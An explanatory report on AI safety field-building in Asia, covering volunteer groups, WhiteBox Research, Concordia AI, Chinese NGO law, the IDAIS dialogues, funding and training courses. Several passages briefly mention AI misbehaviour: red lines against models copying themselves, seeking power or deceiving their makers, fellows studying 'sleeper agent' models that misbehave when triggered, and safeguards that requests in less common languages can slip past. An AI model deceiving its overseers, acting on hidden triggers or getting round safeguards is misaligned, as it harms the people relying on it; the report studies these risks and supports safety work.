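# AI safety field-building in Asia: communities, funding and national AI safety institutes

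## What field-building is and who takes part in it

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Field-building increases the number and skill of the people who do that work, through courses, events, shared offices, fellowships and grants. Field-builders may never write a research paper or test a model themselves, but they aim to help other people become able to. In Asia, volunteers began field-building around 2018, mostly by starting study groups, and charities with paid staff and then governments followed. Asia here means Japan, China, South Korea, India and the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Singapore and the Philippines are the most important ASEAN members for this topic.

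The usual argument for funding such work rather than research itself is the multiplier effect. Asya makes this argument in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, writing as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Suppose someone can spend a short time either doing safety research or trying to persuade an equally talented friend to work on it for a whole career. Trying to persuade the friend probably achieves more, provided that the person's own research would not have been unusually valuable and that persuasion works reasonably often.

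Asya has data on the second condition. In 2023 her team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers. Sixty per cent listed a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were listed most often, by 25%, followed by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, by 20%. The team was surveying the effects of its own grants, and it reached only people who were in the field or close to it, not those who took the same courses and then went into other careers, such as banking. The survey is therefore decent evidence that many people who enter the field have been through groups and courses, but it doesn't show what share of participants go on to enter the field. Asya also includes career stories, which mention Harvard, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and Queensland but no university in Asia.

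### From a first event to a paid post

Take an imaginary software developer in Jakarta, Dewi, who goes to an evening talk about AI risk. For that to happen, somebody had to book a room, find a speaker and advertise. Somebody also has to tell Dewi what to do next, and this is where the first people drop out. Roman, in *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, goes through the route from first contact to employment and lists its "leaks", and an early one is that people become interested and nobody points them to a course or an adviser. (Roman says that some of the leaks are widely agreed on and others are speculation by people who have run or attended programmes, so the list is informed opinion rather than measurement.)

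Dewi finds an introductory course with some weeks of reading and a regular discussion. It needs a reading list, a facilitator who knows the material, and a group that is still active when she applies. Many university groups struggle to start, to stay active and to replace their leaders. Others lose people through technical language and social habits that outsiders find odd. Meeting others in person seems to help at this point. Asya guesses that events often make people take a career change seriously after they have followed the subject online in a detached way. Roman notes that some people never get to an event and that nobody has looked carefully into why. For someone in Jakarta, airfares and visas are plausible reasons.

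Dewi's next step is technical training, where she learns to run experiments on language models. This requires teachers who have done such work, computing time, and weeks in which she can go without her salary. A friend of hers who prefers policy needs training that is more local than a researcher's, because governments often restrict posts to their own citizens and a course about how Washington makes rules is of limited use in an Indonesian ministry.

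The fourth step is a mentored project, in which the newcomer spends some months doing research under an experienced person and produces a paper or a tool. Mentors are scarce, and the best-known programmes turn most applicants away. Roman thinks many of those rejected give up, although a newcomer who applied first to MATS, a selective research programme that began at Stanford, never had much chance and should have started with easier programmes. The field also loses some of the people who are accepted. Some move from fellowship to fellowship without taking a job. Others do not care much about the risks of AI, and may choose a company that builds it over a research organisation that studies its dangers.

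Then Dewi looks for a paid post. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers AI safety and security jobs advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026, about 100 a month. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article based on 25 interviews, mentions an employer that received 670 applications for a single post and a candidate who went through eight stages in eight months. Even so, employers leave positions open for months. Some ask finalists to work in person for several days, which is hard for candidates who live far away or need a visa. Several screen for signs of familiarity with the community, such as attendance at its events. Eighteen of the 25 interviewees were professionals trying to get in, and most had come forward after an earlier article on the subject, so the sample probably includes too many frustrated applicants. But the seven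 organisation leaders and recruiters confirmed the volume of applications.

Few real careers follow this order. One person in Asya's post went to California expecting to stay three days, met someone at a retreat who needed a teaching assistant, stayed six weeks and eventually got a job through the people he met. That kind of luck depends on being where the employers are. Dewi could complete four steps from Jakarta and find that the fifth requires her to emigrate. Field-building in Asia is largely an attempt to put every step, including the last, within her reach.

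### Volunteers, charities, institutes and funders

Volunteer groups are closest to the newcomers. They know the local language and universities, cost very little, and can start quickly. Good projects can begin this way. Asya points out that full-time students started MATS. But volunteers graduate, find jobs or get tired, and a group that is not a legal entity cannot employ anyone or sign a lease. It can, however, supply a charity with applicants and facilitators.

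A charity with staff can run the same course every year, pay mentors, and keep in touch with former participants long enough to learn what they went on to do. Volunteer groups can use its materials and send it their best members. But the charity has no official standing, so it cannot require a company to open a model for inspection, and it can operate only while it has grants.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models, studies their risks and helps write standards, usually without power to regulate. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) names China, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries with one, and CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* adds South Korea. An institute matters to field-builders first as an employer, since it gives people like Dewi a reason to finish their training without leaving the region.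 It may also have access to national security information that charities cannot get. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, summarises a comparison of the early institutes and notes that they need good relations with AI companies to get access to models, which has raised fears for their independence.

Funders pay for most of the charities' work but do little of it themselves. They can fund a job in Manila, for example, but they can't provide someone to do it. They also have limited staff time. Asya's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 with 11 staff, so it probably had little time to get to know small groups in unfamiliar countries.

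Such a group normally applies to a funder for a grant, and the application states what the project will do, who will do it, what it will cost and what would count as success. If the group has no legal entity, it can use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages the money for it, usually for a fee. In regranting, a funder gives a lump sum to a person or organization that then chooses the final recipients. This suits cases where someone nearby can judge the applicants better than the funder can, but the funder gives up control over who gets the money.

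### Two meanings of "AI safety"

These participants do not always mean the same thing by "safety". Many of the early volunteer groups grew out of local chapters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. These groups tend to use the word narrowly, for catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or permanent loss of human control over AI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026) states this view clearly. The main risks it describes are that humanity loses control to highly intelligent systems, or that a small group uses such systems to gain unprecedented power. It lists present harms separately, such as biased outputs, chatbots that endanger children and deepfake fraud, and calls them real and serious, but still argues that work on the longer-term risks needs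 to grow significantly.

The broad meaning starts with harms people already suffer. In *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) begin their list of threats with the scam centres of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. The United Nations estimates that hundreds of thousands of people work in the scam industry, many of them victims of trafficking. AI lets a scammer hold several conversations at once, clone a voice or fake a video. Ee and Kraprayoon's other main concern is that developers build safeguards mostly around widely used languages, so requests in less common ones can sometimes get past them. Typhoon2-Safety, a filter for Thai text, is one local response.

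A ministry would lean towards the second meaning because it answers to citizens who lost their savings this year, and often to colleagues who want AI investment. A volunteer group that formed around catastrophic risk chooses its work by how bad the worst outcome could be. A government's "AI safety programme" may therefore consist of checking chatbots for biased answers in Malay, while a volunteer group in the same city reads about models that deceive their developers, and both use the term correctly. As a result, a graduate of the group's course may have little preparation for a job at the ministry, and a funder concerned with catastrophes may see no reason to pay for a guide to deepfake fraud.

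People disagree about how much this difference matters. Iyer reports complaints that a narrow focus on safety pushes other harms aside, and worries that it slows innovation. 80,000 Hours answers the first criticism by arguing that much research helps with both kinds of harm, since methods for making a model do what its developers intend should help prevent discrimination now and loss of control later. The language problem supports this argument, because a gap in Thai-language safeguards that lets someone get a fraud script might also let them get instructions for a weapon. Ee and Kraprayoon stress that anyone in the world can exploit such a gap. The overlap is smaller for work on copyright or theories about systems that do not exist yet.

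### How many people, and where

The size of the field depends on how it is defined. Under the narrow definition, 80,000 Hours estimated in February 2026 that "only a few thousand people" worldwide focus on the most important challenges from AI. Todd, a co-founder of that organisation, similarly estimates that thousands rather than tens of thousands of people work on misalignment alone, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Todd bases this on familiarity with the organisations in the field, and newer estimates that 80,000 Hours commissioned remain unpublished. The two figures should not count as independent, because one comes from 80,000 Hours and the other from its co-founder.

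Adding up the staff of known AI safety organisations gives a lower figure, about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025 (one full-time equivalent is the work of one full-time employee). About 600 were in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. This count leaves out people who do safety research in ordinary university departments or under another label. It is especially weak for Asia, where it covers a few Chinese organisations, omits many others, and includes none from Japan, Singapore, South Korea or India. A few thousand therefore seems the best available estimate, though a very uncertain one. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* gives a much lower figure for January 2023, around 400 people working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a range of 200 to 1,000. Some of the difference may come from looser counting in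 the newer figure.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable headcount by country. The nearest substitute is research output. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts articles with at least one author from an organisation in a given country, and ETO's *AI safety* has these figures for 2019 to 2024:

| Country | AI safety articles | Share of world total | Highly cited articles | Share of highly cited |
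|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 916 | 16% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 100 | 2% |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | outside top ten | – |
| Singapore | outside top ten | – | 165 | 3% |
| South Korea | outside top ten | – | 99 | 2% |

China clearly publishes the most articles in Asia, and Tsinghua University in Beijing has more highly cited articles than any other organisation in the world. India's output grew almost sixteenfold over the period. Singapore published fewer articles than Japan, but at least one in six of Singapore's were highly cited, compared with at most about one in ten of Japan's.

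These numbers roughly measure safety research in the broad sense. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a machine-learning model picks out the articles using a "very broad definition", with some false positives, and that only articles with English titles and abstracts count. This excludes work published only in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Most of the people who wrote the 2,327 Indian articles are probably not among the few thousand whom 80,000 Hours has in mind, while a course organiser in Manila or an official who tests models in Tokyo may publish nothing and so be missing from the table. The table also assigns papers to countries by the author's employer, so if Dewi takes a post in London, her papers will count for Britain.

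## 2018 to 2022: the first groups in Japan, the Philippines and China

Most of Asia's early AI safety groups grew out of effective altruism chapters, which discussed poverty, animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI. After some years, a few of the chapters' members founded organisations that worked only on AI. By then they had learned how to run a reading group and apply for a small grant.

This origin is hardest to confirm in Japan. According to Koskinen's *Case for Funding AI Safety in Japan* (2026), gatherings on AI safety began there in 2018 but became much more regular after January 2023, when AI Safety Tokyo started. Koskinen, a volunteer director of that group, gives no details of the early gatherings, so it is unclear how large or formal they were. Effective altruists were certainly involved by 2023. The movement's Japanese chapter then had about seven active core members and two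 part-time organisers with grants from its Infrastructure Fund. The chapter had just run its first study group in Japanese on the safety of advanced AI and was helping to set up a separate AI safety organisation.

Much more is known about the Philippines, because one of the founders wrote an account. In 2017 Brian Tan was helping to organise a student career conference when a friend sent a link to 80,000 Hours. Tan read the whole career guide but found nobody else who was as interested. In August 2018 Tan searched Facebook for a chapter in Manila and found none. In October there was a page with about 40 likes, run by Kate Lupango alone. Tan, Lupango and Nastassja "Tanya" Quijano founded EA Philippines that November, as Tan later recalled in a progress report.

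In their first year the three mostly held events with speakers, because they saw the chapter as a serious organisation with ideas to promote, and it took until November to reach 15 to 20 regular attendees. After two years, the chapter probably still had little visible connection to AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports local chapters, gave the three $2,400 for expenses and later a grant that let Tan work on the chapter full-time in 2021. Tan then co-founded WhiteBox Research to train safety researchers in Asia. It was operating by October 2023, about five years after the chapter began as a Facebook page.

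Singapore also had a chapter, a student group at the National University of Singapore and, by 2023, an interest group on AI safety. But the chapter had recently lost its full-time organiser, and volunteers were running it through monthly socials and a WhatsApp group. The city's later importance to the field can't have come from the chapter alone.

EA Hong Kong is older than any of these groups. Brian Tse started it with six friends in 2015, after returning from an exchange at Harvard, where he had first heard of effective altruism. A year later they ran the first EAGx (a conference that a local chapter organises) in Asia. Most members were undergraduates, and relatively few were local Hong Kongers. They had little to do locally once they graduated, so they typically took ordinary jobs and donated part of their salaries, or joined organisations overseas. The chapter nevertheless lasted, and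 in 2026 its managing director brought together the volunteers who started AI Safety Hong Kong.

Groups that began in Africa and Latin America at about this time mostly came from the same kind of network. In Nairobi, the lawyer Cecil Abungu, who had research ties to Cambridge, started the ILINA Program for African researchers. People with links to effective altruism started a safety group in Cape Town. In Latin America, Condor Camp introduced Brazilian students to catastrophic risks in 2022, and Spanish-speaking effective altruists set up a policy research group, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. The likely funders also overlapped, since chapters on every continent could apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Infrastructure Fund, and safety projects to Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. How the money was divided between regions is much less clear. Language is one practical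 difference, since a course in Spanish can serve most of Latin America but one in Japanese serves a single country. Africa and Latin America also had no equivalent of China, a leading AI power where foreign charities face strict legal limits.

### Concordia AI in Beijing

Tse, who founded the Hong Kong chapter, also founded Concordia, the main organisation for AI safety field-building in mainland China. In *Chinese AI*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says he started out in AI at Tsinghua University and a company that made deep-learning hardware, then moved to Britain to study AI policy with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. Back in Beijing, he helped the Beijing Academy of AI write a set of ethical principles and founded Concordia around the same time, probably in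 2019 or 2020.

Tse had argued for something like it beforehand. Todd and Tse (2018), in *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, pointed out that few effective altruists knew much about China, although it was becoming more important to problems they cared about. They suggested that some should specialise in China, for example by advising Western groups on how to work with Chinese counterparts. 80,000 Hours made this one of its priority careers. Its *China-related AI safety and governance* still encourages people to consider it, and lists arguments for and against.

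Concordia's first projects resembled those of a volunteer group elsewhere, but with better-known speakers. A Concordia analyst described them in 2022 in reply to *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, a question from jskatt on an effective altruism forum. The organisation had just finished what it called China's first lecture series on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The lecturers included Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Max Tegmark, and staff translated English papers to attract an audience. Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists who advised the government on AI, had already written in 2021 about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and summarised approaches from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But the analyst thought that many Chinese safety researchers still worked on topics such as robustness, meaning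 whether a model behaves reliably when its inputs are unusual or hostile, and paid less attention to what goals a system should have. Concordia later ran what it describes as the country's first fellowship on AI safety and alignment.

The organisation's best-known product is *State of AI Safety in China*, a series of English-language reports published in 2023, 2024, 2025 and July 2026. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* summarises the first edition, which found that China had powerful tools for governing AI, such as a register of algorithms and mandatory security reviews. It also found that the government could use these tools against risks from the most advanced models, but was not yet doing so.

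In the second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) tried to measure the research itself. They collected papers on the safety of large models to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, and found an average of nearly 15 a month over the latest six months, up from 6 a month over the previous seven. They counted a research group as "key" if one of its members was among the last two or three authors, who usually direct the work, on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. Few of the papers dealt with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

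The rise in papers is probably real, but it may partly reflect a general boom in research on large language models in the year after ChatGPT, because Zhou, Ng and Tse excluded safety work on smaller models. By the time of the podcast, Tse cited about 31 Chinese groups that had published a few safety papers. That number is directly comparable with the earlier 11 only if the threshold stayed the same. In 2025 Concordia also published a report on AI safety in Singapore, which the podcast's notes describe as the first comprehensive analysis of the subject.

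It is unclear how many people work at Concordia AI. Concordia AI (2024) names five staff members who chaired discussions at a forum in Shanghai that July: Tse, a governance lead, a technical programme manager, a research manager and a programme manager. The total is presumably larger, and Concordia was hiring again in autumn 2025. One advertisement, *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, was for a part-time post that required spending at least 70% of the year in Beijing. It appeared on an effective altruism job board, so the organisation still recruits from the movement its founder came from.

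Concordia is a certified social enterprise, a business with a social purpose. GovAI's *Brian Tse* still lists it as Concordia Consulting, and consulting does provide some of its income. In the 2024 report, Zhou, Ng and Tse disclose fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They also state that no government or political group funds the organisation and that the fees were unrelated to the report. They don't name the companies, give the amounts or say whether foundations contribute. These omissions matter because Concordia now grades AI models, some of which may come from current or potential clients.

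Concordia AI began grading models after working with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In 2025 the two published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI, and then a technical report that applied it to more than 20 models in seven areas of risk. Concordia now runs its own Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests leading models and publishes the results. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These findings were unlikely to please Chinese developers, so the fees do not seem to have kept Concordia from publishing unfavourable results.

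Concordia has close ties with officials for a small independent organisation. Its staff take part in committees that write national standards, and one is deputy chief expert of the safety committee of China's AI industry alliance. Each summer it holds a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A deputy secretary-general of the city government opened the 2024 forum. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of Western AI companies. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, proposed that 10% of AI research and development should go to safety, while a law professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University favoured a third.

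A full list of speakers is good evidence that Concordia can bring these people together. There is much less evidence about whether laboratories then test their models differently. The joint framework is the most concrete example, but Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute whose director already speaks publicly about loss of control. Stronger evidence would be a commercial developer changing a release because of Concordia's advice.

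### What Chinese law allows

China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since January 2017, helps explain Concordia's legal form. The law covers foundations, charities and think tanks from outside the mainland, including those from Hong Kong. To register an office with the police, an overseas group first needs a Chinese authority in its field to agree to supervise it. Otherwise it can find a Chinese partner, such as a university or a registered association, which files the planned activity with the police for up to a year at a time. A group that does neither may not run activities on the mainland or pay anyone there to run them on its behalf. No overseas group may fund political activity.

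A student in Manila who wants $5,000 for an AI safety reading group could apply to a foreign fund and receive the money within months. To get the same grant, a student in Shanghai would need an established Chinese institution to take on the project and report it to the police, which few would do for such a small sum on an unfamiliar topic. The law therefore most restricts the small, informal projects that field-building started with everywhere else.

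People have adapted in several ways. Concordia operates as a company and sells its services, since a consulting fee from a business isn't a grant from a foreign charity, though this ties it to work that clients will pay for. University researchers can use Chinese public funds, and separate rules govern their exchanges with foreign universities, which helps explain why most of the groups in Concordia's report belong to universities. Volunteers can meet without funding. A foreign charity can stay abroad, spend its grants there, and have a Chinese institution host any meetings in China.

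Hong Kong has its own legal system, so a group there can become a local charity and accept foreign donations, as AI Safety Hong Kong plans to do. But it couldn't simply pass the money on to Shenzhen, because on the mainland it would count as an overseas organisation too.

### The Safe AI Forum and its dialogues

The Safe AI Forum has stayed abroad. It began as a project of FAR.AI, an American research charity, and organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior scientists from China and the West meet for a few days and try to agree on a public statement. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons and helped lay the groundwork for several arms control treaties.

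The participants include Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Yao signed the first three statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, signed the second and third. Bengio has also taken part.

The statements became more specific over time. At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, the scientists called for governments to register powerful models and for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. A system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers about its abilities. In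 Venice that September they asked states to agree on how to prepare for and respond to a catastrophic AI incident. According to IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, held a further meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. It focused on the risk that AI systems will deceive people, and participants again called for urgent international cooperation.

None of this is binding, because the signatories are mostly academics who were already worried and could not commit their governments or the companies that build the models. The agreement on red lines was still useful because it gave officials in both countries a list that respected scientists from the other side had accepted. Pugwash also worked slowly. It first met in 1957, six years before the treaty that partly banned nuclear tests.

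Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum for its work on AI policy. This is nearly 500 times what the founders of EA Philippines received for their expenses, though the purposes are too different for the ratio to be a good measure of value for money. The grants show that a large funder could support work involving China at scale when the recipient was a foreign organisation with famous participants. It would have been hard to send a similar sum to student groups in Beijing.

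### Does the movement have "almost no connection" to China?

In a 2026 grant application, AI Safety Hong Kong said that the global AI safety movement has "almost no connection" to China's researchers, laboratories or governance bodies. The group had a reason to make the gap look large, since it was asking for money to fill it.

The claim is wrong about researchers. Yao and other leading Chinese scientists have signed joint statements with Western colleagues since 2023. According to Oxford AIGI, Kwan Yee Ng is a manager at Concordia and also a writer for the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio chairs.

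It is also wrong for governance institutions. CAICT's Wei Kai spoke at Concordia's forum, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document on research priorities, lists Hu Naying of CAICT along with people from the Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Concordia AI, the Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub had earlier worked together on *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, a workshop on what the next version should contain, with support from Singapore's media and technology regulator. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the origins of China's state-backed safety association to some of the country's leading AI thinkers.

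The claim is closest to true for laboratories. Shanghai AI Laboratory has worked in depth with Concordia, and some commercial developers may be Concordia's clients. In 2024, Chinese firms including Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent also helped write or review two security standards with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that was cooperation between companies, mostly on how to test products. There is little sign of regular contact between safety organisations abroad and the engineers who train models at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

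The same application credits Concordia and the Safe AI Forum with "valuable bridging work". Its narrower complaint, that very little field-building takes place inside the Chinese industry, is much easier to defend. Zhou, Ng and Tse counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024, and only two dealt mainly with the safety of the most advanced systems. A handful of organisations and the same few senior scientists maintain the existing connections. A young engineer in Hangzhou who became worried about AI could read Concordia's translations and perhaps apply for a fellowship, but would have far fewer local groups to join than someone in Manila or Tokyo.

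## 2023 and 2024: courses that train safety researchers

By 2023, computer science students in Manila could meet other people who worried about AI, read with them and go to their talks, but they had nowhere nearby to learn how to run experiments on language models. Most courses that taught this were in Berkeley and London, and taking one meant interrupting their degrees for weeks or months. Brian Tan, Clark Urzo and Kriz Tahimic founded WhiteBox Research in August 2023 to teach these skills in Manila. They published their plans, goals and forecasts, so their course is one of the easiest in Asia to examine.

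### Why Manila, and why interpretability

WhiteBox Research's founders wanted a research community in Southeast Asia that could complement those in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. The region has about 700 million people and had almost no training in AI safety. They argued in *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila* that the city was suitable because many people there speak English, visas are easy to get, and a furnished one-bedroom flat costs $250 to $400 a month. The local effective altruism chapter also had at least 12 members with a strong interest in AI safety. When a commenter questioned the plan, Tan and Urzo agreed that visiting Berkeley was valuable but replied that many potential researchers in the region would find the trip too expensive or difficult.

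The founders chose to teach only mechanistic interpretability. A researcher might look for the parts of a model that make it write "an" instead of "a", switch them off, and see whether its output changes. A beginner can test such an idea on a small model and quickly find out whether it was wrong. The founders also thought that a small team could do better by teaching one subject in depth, since the existing introductory courses covered many. A list of 200 open problems by Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, gave them a ready supply of exercises.

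This choice is more open to question in 2026 than in 2023. Ajay, a research engineer who teaches AI safety in Tokyo, argues that most interpretability techniques do not scale to current models and that ways to verify what a deployed model is doing will be more useful to governments. Ajay cites Google DeepMind's turn towards more practical goals. The objection would be serious for an institute whose research depended on interpretability, but it is weaker against a beginners' course, because people who learn to test ideas about a model's neurons can use much of the same programming and experimental method to evaluate its behaviour. Tan said in 2024 that WhiteBox used the problems to make its fellows learn quickly, and that it was not counting on the problems being vital to alignment or expecting immediately useful research from the fellows.

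### The first cohort

WhiteBox received 53 applications and accepted 13 people. Applicants solved visual puzzles and wrote about two texts on alignment, then worked through coding problems that GPT-4 could not easily solve, and finally had an interview. This process favoured ability over experience. The average participant was 21, and one had a silver medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Tan acknowledged that, as a result, the teachers had to cover more of the basics and might have to leave much of the interpretability material until the research phase.

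The fellowship had two phases, each taking 10 to 15 hours a week, mostly in an eight-hour Saturday session, so participants could keep their jobs or stay at university. Training ran from late February to mid-May 2024. Participants studied the material beforehand and spent the sessions on exercises. Towards the end, they held a two-day hackathon. The winning team repeated a published study of the "an" neuron in GPT-2 and used its methods to look for the parts of the model that determine whether it outputs "has" or "have".

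Ten of the 13 continued to guided research from June to August. WhiteBox Research reported that six were each working alone on a problem from Nanda's list. Two were interning on a project about catastrophic cybersecurity risks at Apart Research, which runs hackathons and a research fellowship. The other two were studying "sleeper agents", models that behave well until something triggers different behaviour. Renan Araujo, who had directed the first $12,000 to WhiteBox, expected experienced mentors to be the hardest thing to find. The team asked for about 45 minutes a week by video and recruited three mentors from outside.

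The early results were encouraging but small. Four fellows came third in an Apart hackathon on AI security in May 2024, winning $300 for a test of whether models refuse dangerous questions. Another team won first place and $1,000 at an Apart hackathon on AI and democracy, but this is weak evidence about the course because only one of the team's three members was a fellow. The others were Kyle Reynoso, who taught at WhiteBox, and Lexley Villasis. By the end of the training phase, the average participant's stated interest in becoming a safety or interpretability researcher had risen from "neutral" to "interested", meaning it was one of their top three career plans.

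### Forecasts and what followed

In mid-2024 Tan, Urzo and Reynoso each estimated the chance of reaching three goals that year, and WhiteBox Research published the averages.

| Goal for 2024 | Forecast | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows solve or make substantial progress on at least four of Nanda's problems by the end of September | 54% | Six fellows were each working on one that summer |
| At least one fellow gets a research fellowship, job or grant that takes up half their working time or more, and would not have got it without WhiteBox | 75% | Apart had invited five fellows to its research programme |
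| At least four fellows spend 10 hours a week or more on relevant study or projects at the end of the year | 79% | Ten fellows began the research phase, which ended in August |

None of this shows whether WhiteBox met the goals. In final reports to donors, Tan confirmed that the first cohort ran until August and that a second followed, but referred readers to a separate retrospective for the results. The forecasts also assumed full funding for the second cohort. The Long-Term Future Fund approved $93,200 in September 2024, enough for the smaller of two proposed budgets, so it is debatable whether that condition was met.

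The second goal became easier over time. In 2023 the founders wanted to produce at least three people capable of serious interpretability research, for example by becoming fellows at the highly selective MATS. By spring 2024 they wanted one person in a full-time fellowship, and by summer a half-time place in a less selective programme was enough. The team raised its forecast from 52% to 75% when the invitations from Apart arrived. These adjustments were sensible for a new organisation with young students, but meeting the final goal would have meant much less than meeting the original one.

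WhiteBox wanted at least 12 people in the second cohort to finish training and 10 to finish their research. It estimated that if it met its 2024 goals, it would have a 55% chance of making progress on eight more problems between January and May 2025, a 65% chance of placing two more people in fellowships or jobs, and an 89% chance of having four more fellows studying 10 hours a week. Tan's final reports do not give these outcomes either.

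Some of the people around the course are easier to trace. Tahimic had left by spring 2024. According to *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, the notice for an event in the Philippines, Reynoso became WhiteBox's learning director and mentored fellows in the Philippines and elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region. He later held a research fellowship at Pivotal. Villasis became president of AI Safety Diliman, a group in Metro Manila. Clement Neo, one of the three mentors, was working at the Singapore AI Safety Institute by September 2025, according to NTU's *TAISP Talk on Mechanistic Interpretability with Clement Neo* (2025). These careers show that WhiteBox belonged to a network of capable people, but they reveal little about what happened to its 13 fellows, because one of these three was a teacher, one a hackathon teammate and one a mentor. It is also unclear whether WhiteBox still runs courses.

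Training in Manila has since broadened to include governance. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) previews the final projects of AI Safety Diliman's first governance accelerator. One tests whether language models favor a side in the impeachment of Sara Duterte, and whether their responses change with the language of the question. Another holds workshops with outsourcing workers about how AI affects their targets and how employers monitor them. A third examines how a country that mostly buys its AI from abroad could turn safety principles into law. Participants need to know Philippine institutions for these projects, but could do them without studying a model's internals.

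### Courses from abroad

Most organisers in Asia have adapted an existing course instead of designing their own, which saves months of work. It also means participants in Kathmandu and London have often covered the same material, so later programmes can judge applications more easily.

BlueDot Impact, a British training organisation, supplies much of the introductory material. Its courses consist mainly of reading and group discussion, so a local organiser can run similar ones without a laboratory or an expert in machine learning. Urzo had facilitated a BlueDot course before starting WhiteBox. AI Safety Hong Kong planned two five-week courses for 10 to 15 people each, the first in late 2026. They would use BlueDot's curriculum with extra readings from a Chinese and regional perspective. AI Safety Nepal, whose founder Yunika Bajracharya took two BlueDot courses, planned a five-week fellowship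 followed by three months of project mentorship, for about $11,000 in total.

BlueDot Impact also brings former participants together. Its first community event in Singapore, *AI Safety Meet-Up Singapore*, drew 91 people. In February 2026 it held the *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event*, an online meeting where organisers in India discussed their work with each other.

The next step up is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a five-week full-time programme whose exercises teach people to build and examine language models. ARENA lets others use its material, and the main organisation doing so across Asia is TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, which began in Australia. TARA's participants meet in their own city every Saturday for 14 weeks and work in pairs, with online help from an experienced teaching assistant. One assistant can support about 26 people in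 two cities. This partly solves the problem that Araujo saw at WhiteBox, because a city can hold the course before it has its own experts.

*Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes TARA's 2025 pilot in Sydney and Melbourne. The pilot admitted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. Each participant paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back for completing the course, which probably helped participants finish. The full ARENA curriculum would take 25 weeks at one ARENA day per week, so the pilot left out reinforcement learning, the training of models through rewards, and several participants missed it. The pilot cost about 900 Australian dollars per participant, but the organisers were volunteers or had other grants, and the venues were free.

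TARA expanded into Asia in 2026. Its founder, Kyriacos, announced that it had accepted about 75 people in six cities for the first round, with places still open in Manila, Tokyo, Singapore and three Australian cities. *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* added Taipei, Hong Kong, Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad to the possible locations for the second round, with the final choice depending on demand. Ajay reports teaching the ARENA material to more than 20 students in Tokyo, and more recently in Taipei and Hong Kong, apparently for TARA. STARA had earlier proposed using the same curriculum to train 12 people in Singapore.

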